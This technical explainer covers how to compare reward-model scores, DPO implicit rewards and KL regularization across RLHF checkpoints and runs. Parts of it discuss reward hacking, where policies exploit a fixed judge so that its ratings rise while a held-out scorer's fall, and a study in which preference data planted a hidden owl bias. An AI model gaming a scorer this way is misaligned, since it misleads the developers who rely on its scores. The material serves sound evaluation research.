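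A reward model can also be trained on labels that are meant to have the same meaning on every prompt. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used what people wrote next in real conversations with a chatbot. A language model sorted these follow-up messages by satisfaction, from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), which gave 186,000 labeled responses. The reward model estimates the probability that a response gets above each level, and its score is the expected level. Adding a constant to one prompt's scores would make them fit these labels worse, so this kind of training determines each prompt's offset.

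The team tested WildReward on 948 responses from other conversations, measuring how often a response that had pleased its user scored higher than one that had not, across all prompts. WildReward did better than reward models trained on pairs, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same procedure as its training labels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included it in their HelpSteer test, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, no better than those selected by the other six models.

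User satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of quality, since people often complain when a model correctly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels of 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy on pairs where refusing was the better response fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

### Why the same score can change meaning

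A reward model learns from a particular set of responses, and as the policy trains, its responses become less like that set. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates long answers, and most answers in its training data have 100 to 300 words. An early checkpoint gains a point by making fewer mistakes, and a later one gains another point by writing 900 words. The reward model and the prompts are the same, but the second point doesn't represent the same improvement as the first.

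Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines a policy's proxy gap as its mean score minus its true mean quality, with both on the same scale. For two checkpoints,

difference in score = difference in quality + difference in gap.

If the scorer overrates every response by 2 points, the error cancels when you compare two checkpoints' scores. It doesn't cancel if the later checkpoint has learned to write the kind of response that the scorer overrates.

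KL divergence limits how much the gap can change. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, then

|gap(π) − gap(π_ref)| ≤ M √(KL/2).

When scores and quality both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the gap can then change by at most 0.2. From 2 nats upward, the formula gives a limit of 2 or more, which is useless because the gap can't change by more than 2 anyway. Just sampling 20 responses and keeping the one with the highest score can move a policy by about 2 nats.

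Even below that point, a policy that has moved further doesn't necessarily have a larger gap. In Wahi's example, the reference policy gives three equally good responses the same probability, and the scorer overrates the second by 1 point, so the gap is 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% moves the policy by 0.28 nats and reduces the gap to 0.15. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% moves it by only 0.013 nats but increases the gap to 0.40.

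The gap can also stay almost constant. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge to grade a small language model's answers during 100 steps of training, and checked 25,600 of those answers against an answer key. The average reward was always 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so if the reward rose by 0.10 between two checkpoints, accuracy rose by 0.08 to 0.12. The run was short and used questions with known answers, which were needed to show that the gap was stable.

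### Fixed judges over whole training runs

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tracks fixed judges through training runs on short stories, which, like other creative writing, have no correct answers to check against. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict, rather than scoring each one.

The held-out scorer, called Gold, is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with readers' votes as the labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Gold then labeled about 22,000 more pairs, which the team used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-only" judges learned from examples to give a verdict directly, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning.

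The team then used each judge to train a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At every step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and a DPO update moved the policy toward the chosen story. Every 10 steps, for about 460 steps, the team collected the policy's stories on a fixed set of prompts. They used pairwise verdicts to give each snapshot of the policy two Elo ratings, one under its own judge and one under Gold.

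Each evaluator's ratings come from a separate fit, so a rating of 1,800 under a judge and one of 800 under Gold are not on the same scale. Even Gold's ratings depend on which snapshots are in the fit. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, the highest Gold rating was 961 in one set of snapshots and 1,488 in another.

On pairs of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than the answer-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained on the answer-only judge reached a higher peak score under Gold. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points.

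The same thing happened with different versions of one thinking judge. The version saved after 250 steps of its own training agreed with Gold on fewer pairs than the version saved after 300 steps (79.2% versus 82.3%), but it produced the better policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest this may be because agreement on human stories gives every pair equal weight, while during policy training the judge sees pairs that the policy wrote, and its mistakes on some of them change the policy more than its mistakes on others. They couldn't measure this effect.

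The ranking of the two kinds of judge may not be reliable. Gold is an answer-only model from the same family, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When the team had a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of run, it chose the answer-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak rating began with the same line. Gold compares two responses to one prompt, so its ratings can't account for repetition across prompts.

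A fixed reward model can rate a later checkpoint higher even when another scorer rates it much lower. In the clearest example, a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on a thinking judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating under that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating under Gold fell from 803 to 501. The judge and the test prompts stayed the same. Someone who saw only the judge's ratings would have kept the last checkpoint, which Gold rated about 300 points lower than the earlier one.

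The team also varied the regularization strength β, using an answer-only judge and five values from 0.1 down to 0.002. The smallest value gave the highest Gold ratings, peaking at 1,122 compared with 357 for the largest, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The judge's ratings rose along with Gold's, so weaker regularization didn't just produce more exploitation of the judge over this period.

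These runs had the same number of steps, but the policies had moved very different distances. At their peaks, the recorded KL divergence, which the team had smoothed, was about 0.06 for β = 0.1 and 0.89 for β = 0.002. The β = 0.1 run reached its highest rating, about 378, at its last snapshot, step 260. It may have been slower rather than worse, which a longer run could have tested.

### Peak, final or matched step

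Raychev and colleagues also trained a policy on an untrained thinking judge, which was the same base model without any training on Gold's labels. Which judge looks better depends on when we compare the policies:

| Gold rating of the policy | Trained judge | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of each run | 803 | 542 |
| Step 450 | 577 | 414 |
| Step 460 | 501 | 542 |

The trained judge leads by 261 points at the peaks and by 163 at step 450, but trails by 41 at step 460. A swing of 204 points in ten steps is probably mostly noise. Averaged over the two late snapshots, the trained judge leads by 61 points (539 to 478), much less than at the peaks.

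Comparing peaks shows the best checkpoint a developer could have kept, assuming they had a held-out scorer to find it. Comparing final checkpoints shows what they would get by training for as long as planned and keeping the result. Comparing at a matched step gives each run the same number of updates but favors whichever run learns faster.

The peak is also biased upward, because the highest of 47 noisy ratings is likely to be one where the noise was favorable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes this in an agent that answered questions by searching. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset, where the 95% margin of error is around 16 points. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another, but only 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 questions from each. It was still the best version of the agent, but the earlier scores were 7 to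 11 points too high.

Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. The measured benefit of choosing can then be small. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied 60 runs in which models learned from worked math solutions. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples improved test accuracy by only 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. The models in these runs had no training scorer to exploit. In preference training, where the Gold rating can drop by 300 points late in a run, developers have more to gain from choosing an earlier checkpoint.

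### How much of a difference is noise?

If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, we should subtract their scores prompt by prompt and calculate the uncertainty from those differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this wherever possible. It is especially useful for reward scores because the subtraction also removes each prompt's offset from the margin of error.

For example, suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, mostly because of offsets, and the difference between two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.19 if the two sets of scores are treated as unrelated, and 0.045 if the paired differences are used. Only the paired calculation would clearly distinguish an improvement of 0.2 points from noise.

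*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. In an unpaired comparison, the difference between the runs was indistinguishable from noise. Pairing the results by task made the difference 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, because averaging reduces the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same task.

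Wang also warns against judging two runs just by whether their curves stay apart. Every point on both curves uses the same tasks, so one run can stay ahead throughout because those tasks happen to suit it.

Pairing can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but not that its training method is better. To compare methods, developers need to repeat the training with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the data. In one setting in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), two DPO runs that differed only in their seeds scored 16.45% and 12.43%. In another, three seeds all gave exactly 51.18%, which suggests that changing the seed there had no effect on training.

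Seed variation can make one result of an experiment inconclusive without undermining another. *QLPO* (2026) compares a method for shortening a model's reasoning with ordinary GRPO, using three seeds for each. On the larger model, average accuracy was 69.0% against 68.7%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, so there is no good evidence that either method is more accurate. But the new method's responses were 27% shorter, a much clearer difference.

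Running enough seeds can take a lot of compute. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change it tested to the data or training recipe. It estimated that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Raychev and colleagues had one run per setting, so their margins of error don't include variation between seeds.

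How much a score varies near the end of a single run can hint at how much it would vary between runs, and it takes less compute to measure. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with different seeds or data orders. Benchmark scores that varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs. These models were learning to predict text, and preference training may behave differently, but the check can still help a developer decide which benchmarks to distrust.

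Finally, keeping a reward model fixed also requires keeping the software that runs it the same. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* investigates a user's report that one reward model's accuracy on preference pairs was 0.429, 0.476 or 0.480, depending on whether the software processed one, two or three examples at a time. This batch size should not affect accuracy, but the software pads shorter texts to match the longest in a batch and cuts off texts that are too long, and errors in either step can change a score. Small rounding differences can also change which text scores higher when a pair's scores are nearly equal.

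In the newsletter's tests, raising the batch size from 1 to 5 increased accuracy from 43.1% to 47.7%, while the average score of the preferred responses changed by less than 0.001. After fixes to padding and truncation, and with the correct prompt format, accuracy stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% at every batch size tested.

Correcting the prompt format, by contrast, raised the average scores of both preferred and rejected responses by about 1 point but changed the margin between them by less than 0.1. If a team corrected the format halfway through a run, the mean reward would jump by about a point without any change in the policy. The team can rule this out by rescoring the earlier checkpoint's saved responses with the current software before comparing that checkpoint with a newer one.

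## Can DPO's implicit rewards be compared across runs?

DPO has no separate reward model to hold fixed. The implicit reward is calculated from the policy itself, so the scorer changes at every training step. Training software usually calculates this reward for the responses in the preference data, not for new responses from the policy. The reward reflects how much training has changed the probability of an existing response, but two runs can report the same reward after changing that probability by very different amounts.

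### What sets the size of an implicit reward

DPO's implicit reward for a response is β times the natural log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference policy's. Suppose two runs both report a reward margin of 2.0 on the same pair of responses. If the first run used β = 0.1, the log ratio is 20 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, which means training multiplied the odds of producing the preferred response instead of the rejected one by about 500 million. If the second run used β = 0.5, the difference is 4, and training multiplied the odds by about 55.

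Both runs predict that people would choose the preferred response 88% of the time, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses the margin after it is multiplied by β. If both runs fitted the same preferences perfectly, their margins would be equal whatever their values of β. Two runs with equal margins fit a preference equally well, but their policies can be very different.

The reference policy also affects the reward, and changing it can change the sign of the margin. Suppose a trained policy favors the preferred response over the rejected one by 10 nats, and β = 0.1. If the reference policy favors it by 2 nats, the difference in log ratios is 8 nats and the margin is 0.8. If the reference policy favors it by 11 nats, the margin is −0.1. When developers train in stages and use the first stage's policy as the reference for the second, the second stage's margins start at 0, however good that policy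 was.

The reference can even change during a run. The *DPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used training tool describes an option that mixes the current policy into the reference. By default, it does this every 512 steps, with a weight of 0.6 on the current policy. Each update to the reference shrinks the rewards toward 0, even though the policy hasn't changed.

Response length matters because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, therefore write the implicit reward as a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats, a response of 100 tokens gains 5 nats and one of 400 tokens gains 20. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.5 and 2.0. Cutting off long texts also changes the sum, and Hugging Face's tool does this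 after 1,024 tokens by default.

Finally, the implicit reward of a single response leaves out β log Z(x), and the size of this missing term depends on β. In the earlier toy case, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and true rewards of 1 and 3, the optimal policies for two values of β are:

| | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better response | 65% | 40% |
| Its implicit reward | 1.18 | 1.41 |
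| Reward margin | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Missing term, β log Z | 1.82 | 1.59 |

The better response has a higher reward in the run with β = 2, but that run's policy produces it less often. Both runs are optimal for their own β, so neither result is an error.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO's loss does not train the policy to keep individual rewards calibrated. The term missing from the implicit reward acts like an offset for each prompt, but it also depends on β and the reference policy.

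### What training logs report

Hugging Face's tool logs four numbers based on the implicit reward. The chosen reward is the average implicit reward of the preferred responses, and the rejected reward is the average for the rejected ones. The margin is the average difference between the two. Accuracy, often called reward accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

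We can see which of these stay the same when β changes by calculating them for one policy with two values of β. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 nats and that of the rejected response by 6 nats.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Rejected reward | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Margin | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Counts as correct in the accuracy | Yes | Yes |
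| DPO loss | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Only the accuracy stays the same, because it depends on which reward is higher and not on the size of the gap. Dividing the rewards and the margin by β converts them back to nats, the same unit in every run. The results measure how far the probabilities have moved from the reference, but a larger movement isn't necessarily an improvement.

Different tools may also log metrics under different conventions. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* lists the same four metrics and describes the margin as the average difference between the chosen and rejected rewards. In its sample log, the rewards are 0.0536 and 0.0322, a difference of about 0.021, but the logged margin is 0.0021. An extra factor of β would explain this if β was 0.1. The logged loss of 0.684 also fits the larger value better, since an average margin of 0.0021 would give a loss of at least 0.692. Someone who compared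 this margin with one from another tool could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Numerical precision can also change the rewards. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose own weights were stored in a 4-bit format to save memory. The final margin on the training pairs was 7.12 in that format, but 2.95 when Yuan loaded the same adapters onto the original model in 16-bit precision. In 4-bit, pairs that differed in writing style had a larger average margin than pairs in which one response called the wrong tool (8.12 against 4.92), but in 16-bit the order was reversed (2.47 against 4.02). Rescaling the margins can't correct a reversed order, so anyone comparing margins between runs should calculate them all at the same precision.

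The loss in the table falls from 0.51 to 0.13 without any change in the policy, so the DPO loss can't rank runs with different values of β. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) makes this point when comparing models trained with β between 0.04 and 0.64, and uses accuracy on held-out preference pairs instead.

Their experiment tested whether preference data can pass on a hidden bias. Using ordinary preference datasets, they measured how much the instruction "You really love owls" made a small language model favor each pair's preferred response. They kept the pairs with the largest effect and trained the model on them with DPO, without the instruction. Then they asked the trained model for short stories and counted how many featured owls. Before training, 0.5% of its stories did.

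Each model saw every pair once, so the researchers could check whether the model ranked a pair correctly by implicit reward just before training on it. They averaged this accuracy over the last 10% of training. When they raised β from 0.04 to 0.16, accuracy and the share of owl stories both went up. At β = 0.64, accuracy was higher still, but the share of owl stories fell.

Unlike the loss, held-out accuracy has the same unit at every β, but it only measures how well a model sorts existing pairs. The most accurate model was not the one that had picked up the most owl bias.

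### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

A pair can count as correct in the reward accuracy even if the policy is still more likely to produce the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy favors the rejected response by 10 nats, and the trained policy favors it by 4. The preferred response has gained 6 nats relative to the rejected one, so its implicit reward is higher, but the policy is still about 55 times as likely to produce the rejected response.

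In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the stricter measure ranking accuracy. It is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They consider it more important in practice than reward accuracy because users get responses sampled from the policy, not from the ratio between the policy and the reference.

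In tests, chat models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most of the common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair, four models ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly. Using the average log-probability per token instead of the total raised this to 53% or 54%.

Length explains some of these low scores. Each additional token lowers a response's total probability, and people often prefer longer responses, so a good policy can give the preferred response the lower probability. Averaging the probability per token reduces this effect, but a model doesn't sample responses according to that average. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

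They also calculated how well a perfectly trained policy would do. If a share α of raters prefer y_w to y_l, the optimal policy satisfies

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

Suppose 75% of raters prefer y_w, so the odds are 3 to 1. With β = 0.1, perfect training multiplies the reference policy's odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which adds about 11 nats to the log-odds. That is enough to correct a reference policy that favors the wrong response by 10 nats. With β = 0.5, it multiplies the odds by only 9, adding 2.2 nats, so the ranking stays wrong. A run with a high β can therefore have lower ranking accuracy even when it has optimized its objective perfectly.

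But this doesn't explain most of the low scores on AlpacaFarm. Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal accuracy for a range of β values, and the median for each of the four models was between 93% and 99%, measured by total probability.

To find out why real training falls short, they used DPO to train three models on human preference data. In the main example, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss fell steadily and the margins grew. But at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in margin came from pairs that were already in the right order.

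When the reference policy ranks a pair incorrectly, the DPO loss on that pair can fall far below its starting value of 0.69 before the ranking changes. If the reference policy favors the rejected response by c nats, the new policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.31 when c is 10, and below 0.007 when c is 50, a gap that long responses can easily produce.

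Ranking accuracy doesn't always predict how people or judges rate the policy's own responses either. Chen and colleagues followed the same 2.8-billion-parameter model through one pass over the data and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still falling. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found only a weak link between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate.

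Chen and colleagues suggest that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability the model learned before preference training. Their data show that the two measures diverged, but don't establish why. The models are old, but the distinction still matters because training tools still log reward accuracy as "accuracy".

### Why the margin can grow while both rewards fall

DPO's loss falls whenever the preferred response gains on the rejected one. It can do that while losing probability, as long as the rejected response loses more. Here is an example with three possible responses and β = 1:

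| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 40% | 30% | −0.29 |
| Rejected | 40% | 10% | −1.39 |
| Not in the data | 20% | 60% | +1.10 |

The margin has grown from 0 to 1.10 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.29. But the policy now mostly writes a response that no labeler has compared with the others, and the logged rewards don't show whether that response is excellent or terrible.

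Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a mathematical reason to expect falling rewards. If we average the implicit reward over the reference policy's own responses, we get

−β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This is 0 when training starts, because the two policies are identical. KL divergence can't be negative, so the average has to fall as soon as the policy's distribution changes. (The KL divergence here averages over the reference policy's responses, whereas the training penalty averages over the new policy's.)

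The formula doesn't require the preferred responses to lose probability. But developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so its typical responses resemble the preferred ones. In the paper's experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, when the researchers did this, the chosen and rejected rewards both fell and the margin between them grew. When they skipped that step, the chosen reward stayed above 0. So a chosen reward of −1 in one run and +1 in another may reflect only a difference in how developers prepared the reference policy.

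A few tokens can account for much of the fall. Im and colleagues measured the log ratio of each token after DPO training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most tokens moved by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the lowest log ratio in a response was typically around −10. With β = 0.1, one such token lowers the reward of the whole response by 1.0, as much as 100 tokens that each fall by 0.1 nats. When Im and colleagues added a penalty for changing the combined probability of the two responses, measured per token, the preferred responses kept roughly the same likelihood throughout training.

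Similar margins can also hide different chosen rewards. Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, once with ordinary DPO and once with their own method, ACPO, which weakens the push against the rejected response once the margin is large enough. Both runs used β = 0.1:

| | DPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward | about +2 | about +10 |
| Rejected reward | about −25 | about −20 |
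| Margin | about 27 | about 30 |
| Score on POPE, a test for objects wrongly seen in images | 86.9 | 89.2 |

The model scored 88.5 on POPE before either kind of training, so DPO lowered its score and ACPO raised it slightly. This fits the researchers' view that a model becomes less faithful to the image when preferred responses become less probable. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the higher chosen reward caused the improvement. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose before it fell, and at +2 the preferred responses were still more probable than under the reference policy.

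Yuan's run is an extreme case of a margin that grew because the rejected responses became less likely. This accounted for at least 96% of the margin at every checkpoint. By the end of training, the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen by an average of 0.05 nats per token, while that of the rejected responses had fallen by 14.2. That drop reduces the probability of a typical rejected token by a factor of more than a million.

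The method added a term that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred responses likely, which probably held the chosen reward near 0. There was no run without this term, so we can't tell what ordinary DPO would have done with the same data. Hugging Face's documentation describes suppression of rejected responses as typical of DPO.

Yuan also tested the model on three tasks as the margin grew. Its accuracy at extracting facts from a financial text hardly changed, and its accuracy at writing tool calls fell by 3.5 points. But its accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%, averaged over eight seeds. The training pairs included no examples of this sorting task.

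A larger margin didn't always mean more damage. Accuracy on the sorting task was 58.7% when the margin was about 3, and had recovered slightly when it reached 7. Yuan doesn't attribute the damage to suppressing rejected responses, because the same updates also changed the model in other ways. In other cases, DPO has shifted probability from preferred responses to worse ones, and some models have refused fewer harmful requests after DPO.

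### Length-normalized and reference-free rewards

Yuan's margin of 7 and Huang's margin of 27 have different units. Yuan used length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens. With β = 0.5, a margin of 7 is a difference of 14 nats per token. Huang used ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, so a margin of 27 is a difference of 270 nats between whole responses. If both responses in a pair were 100 tokens long, Yuan's margin would be the larger one, at 1,400 nats.

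That conversion works only when both responses have the same length. If they don't, normalization can change which response has the higher reward. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens and has gained 10 nats, while the rejected one has 60 tokens and has gained 6. Ordinary DPO gives the preferred response the higher reward, by 4 nats. But the preferred response gained only 0.05 nats per token, against 0.10 for the rejected one, so length-normalized DPO gives the rejected response the higher reward. Length normalization can therefore change reward accuracy, even though a change of β doesn't.

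Other variants drop the reference policy. The chipmaker Cerebras publishes DPO code with an option to ignore the supplied reference model and treat all responses as equally probable under the reference. The margin is then β times the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It is positive exactly when the policy ranks the pair correctly, so reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are the same except for ties.

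SimPO, a popular alternative to DPO, removes the reference and also normalizes by length. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token. Im and colleagues give its loss as

−log σ(β [a_w − a_l − γ]),

where a_w and a_l are the two averages and γ is a target that the developer sets for the difference between them. If β is 2 and γ is 0.5, two responses with equal averages have a loss of 1.31, while DPO gives a pair with equal rewards a loss of 0.69. SimPO's margins don't start at 0 either, because the starting model already finds some responses more likely than others.

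Before multiplying by β, the four kinds of reward compare as follows:

| Method | Quantity | What zero means | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Total log ratio | Policy and reference agree on the response | Nats per response |
| Length-normalized DPO | Average log ratio | Policy and reference agree on the response | Nats per token |
| Reference-free DPO | Total log-probability | Policy is certain to write the response | Nats per response |
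| SimPO | Average log-probability | Policy is certain to write the response | Nats per token |

Huang and colleagues left SimPO out of their plot of rewards during training because its rewards are on a different scale. A developer who has saved the policies can instead calculate the same quantity for all of them, such as the total log-probability of each response in a shared set of pairs. The numbers then have the same zero and unit, whichever method trained each policy. To find out which policy writes better responses, the developer still has to sample new responses from each policy and have a held-out scorer judge them.

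## How should runs with different regularization strengths be compared?

Suppose two runs use the same reward model, prompts and reference policy, but one has β = 0.5 and the other has β = 0.25. The second run will usually end with the higher reward, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference. But moving further also lets it exploit the reward model's errors more. To compare the runs fairly, we need to know how far each policy moved, and we can't infer that from β alone.

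### β depends on the unit of the reward

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Here are the optimal policies for a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy:

| Reward gap | β | Probability of the better response | KL divergence |
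|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 nats |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98% | 0.60 nats |
| 1 | 0.25 | 98% | 0.60 nats |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.33 nats |

The first two rows have the same β, but the second policy has moved almost twice as far. If two teams train with β = 0.5 on reward models whose scores have different units, their regularization strengths differ.

Changing the reference policy during a run also changes the effective β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes, called "reference resets". If a run reaches its optimum, takes that policy as the new reference and trains to the optimum again, the factor exp(r/β) applies twice. The final policy is then optimal for β/2 relative to the original reference, even though β in the code stayed the same.

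Some recent training runs use no KL penalty, so the resulting policy depends on how the developer trained it and when they stopped.

Even with a penalty, a run may stop well short of its optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested this by changing how much a reward model pays for features such as headers and lists. They then continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and measured how much more or less it used those features. Their theory predicts that after t steps the change is proportional to

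Δr · (1 − e^(−ηβt))/β,

where Δr is the change in the reward for the feature and η is the speed of learning. Early in training this is close to Δr · ηt, which doesn't contain β. Only later does it approach Δr/β. So doubling the rewards and halving β have the same effect at the end of training, but not at the start. (Adam, the usual optimizer, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, so in practice doubling the rewards may have little early effect either.)

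In the experiments, the early response didn't depend on β. The later response leveled off at about half of what the theory implies, as if something besides the penalty were also limiting how far the policy moved. In one experiment that increased the reward for a feature, the fitted effective strength was β + 0.0065. The main runs used β = 0.005, so halving it would lower the effective strength from 0.0115 to 0.009 and increase the final response by 28%, instead of doubling it. In a second test, the extra term was estimated at 0.0029, which would make the increase 46%.

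The penalty can also fail because of a coding mistake. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes an incorrect way of calculating the penalty's gradient that doesn't enforce the penalty at any value of β. If two runs had this mistake, neither would be regularized, even if their β values differed.

### Standardizing rewards within a group

GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group of responses. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 therefore changes nothing, and a given KL coefficient β has the same effect at either scale. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, sampled 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04.

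Group size also affects how strongly a given β regularizes a GRPO run. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that the method's optimum doesn't follow the usual exponential formula. In groups of two, standardization keeps only which response scored higher. In very large groups, it divides the reward by its standard deviation under the current policy. By their analysis, with the two equally likely responses and β = 0.5, the better response ends up with a probability of 81% in groups of two and 95% in very large groups, whether the reward gap is 1, 2 or 100.

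Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts whose rewards vary little, so the penalty has less relative effect on them. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan safe trajectories, found that its rewards varied more in groups with unsafe trajectories. The division therefore gave less weight to the cases that mattered most for safety. *Plan-R1*'s rewards ran from 0 to 1, so the standard deviation was at most 0.5 and the division at least doubled them. Removing the division without retuning β would have let the penalty outweigh the rewards.

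In another experiment, the division changed the final policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) used a reward with a diversity bonus that should keep the policy producing two different answers. With groups of four, standardization moved the predicted balance between the two answers from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

The penalty's strength also depends on where the code applies it. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the loss, separately from the standardized rewards. If a developer instead subtracts it from the rewards before standardizing them, standardization rescales the penalty too. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), when answers are either right or wrong and a share p is right, this multiplies the penalty by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The multiplier is 2 when half the answers are right and about 10 when 99%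 are, so the penalty's weight varies between prompts and during training.

### Reward with and without the penalty

Training logs can contain two different numbers called "reward". One is the reward model's score. The other is a penalized reward, which is that score minus β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, usually maximizes this penalized reward, whose average is the regularized objective, E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

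A penalized reward can't be compared between runs with different β, because β is part of its definition. We can see this by scoring two of the policies from the table above with both values of β, giving the worse response a reward of 0 and the better one a reward of 1:

| Policy | Mean reward | KL divergence | Penalized, β = 0.5 | Penalized, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response 88% of the time | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
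| Better response 98% of the time | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

With β = 0.5 the first policy has the higher penalized reward, and with β = 0.25 the second does. Each is the best possible policy for its own β. The first policy's penalized reward also rises from 0.72 to 0.80, but only because the lower β reduces the penalty for the same movement. So when a developer lowers β and the penalized reward goes up, the policy may not have changed.

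The mean reward without the penalty is defined the same way in both runs, but it favors the run that moved further from the reference model. Reporting it with the KL divergence lets readers compare the runs.

### Comparing runs at the same KL divergence

One way to compare the runs is to choose checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the run with β = 0.5 ends at 4 nats with a held-out score of 0.9, and the run with β = 0.25 ends at 16 nats with a score of 1.1. If the second run had also scored 0.9 when it passed 4 nats, the weaker penalty only let it continue further along the same curve of score against KL. If it had scored 0.6 at that point, the stronger penalty produced a higher score for the same divergence.

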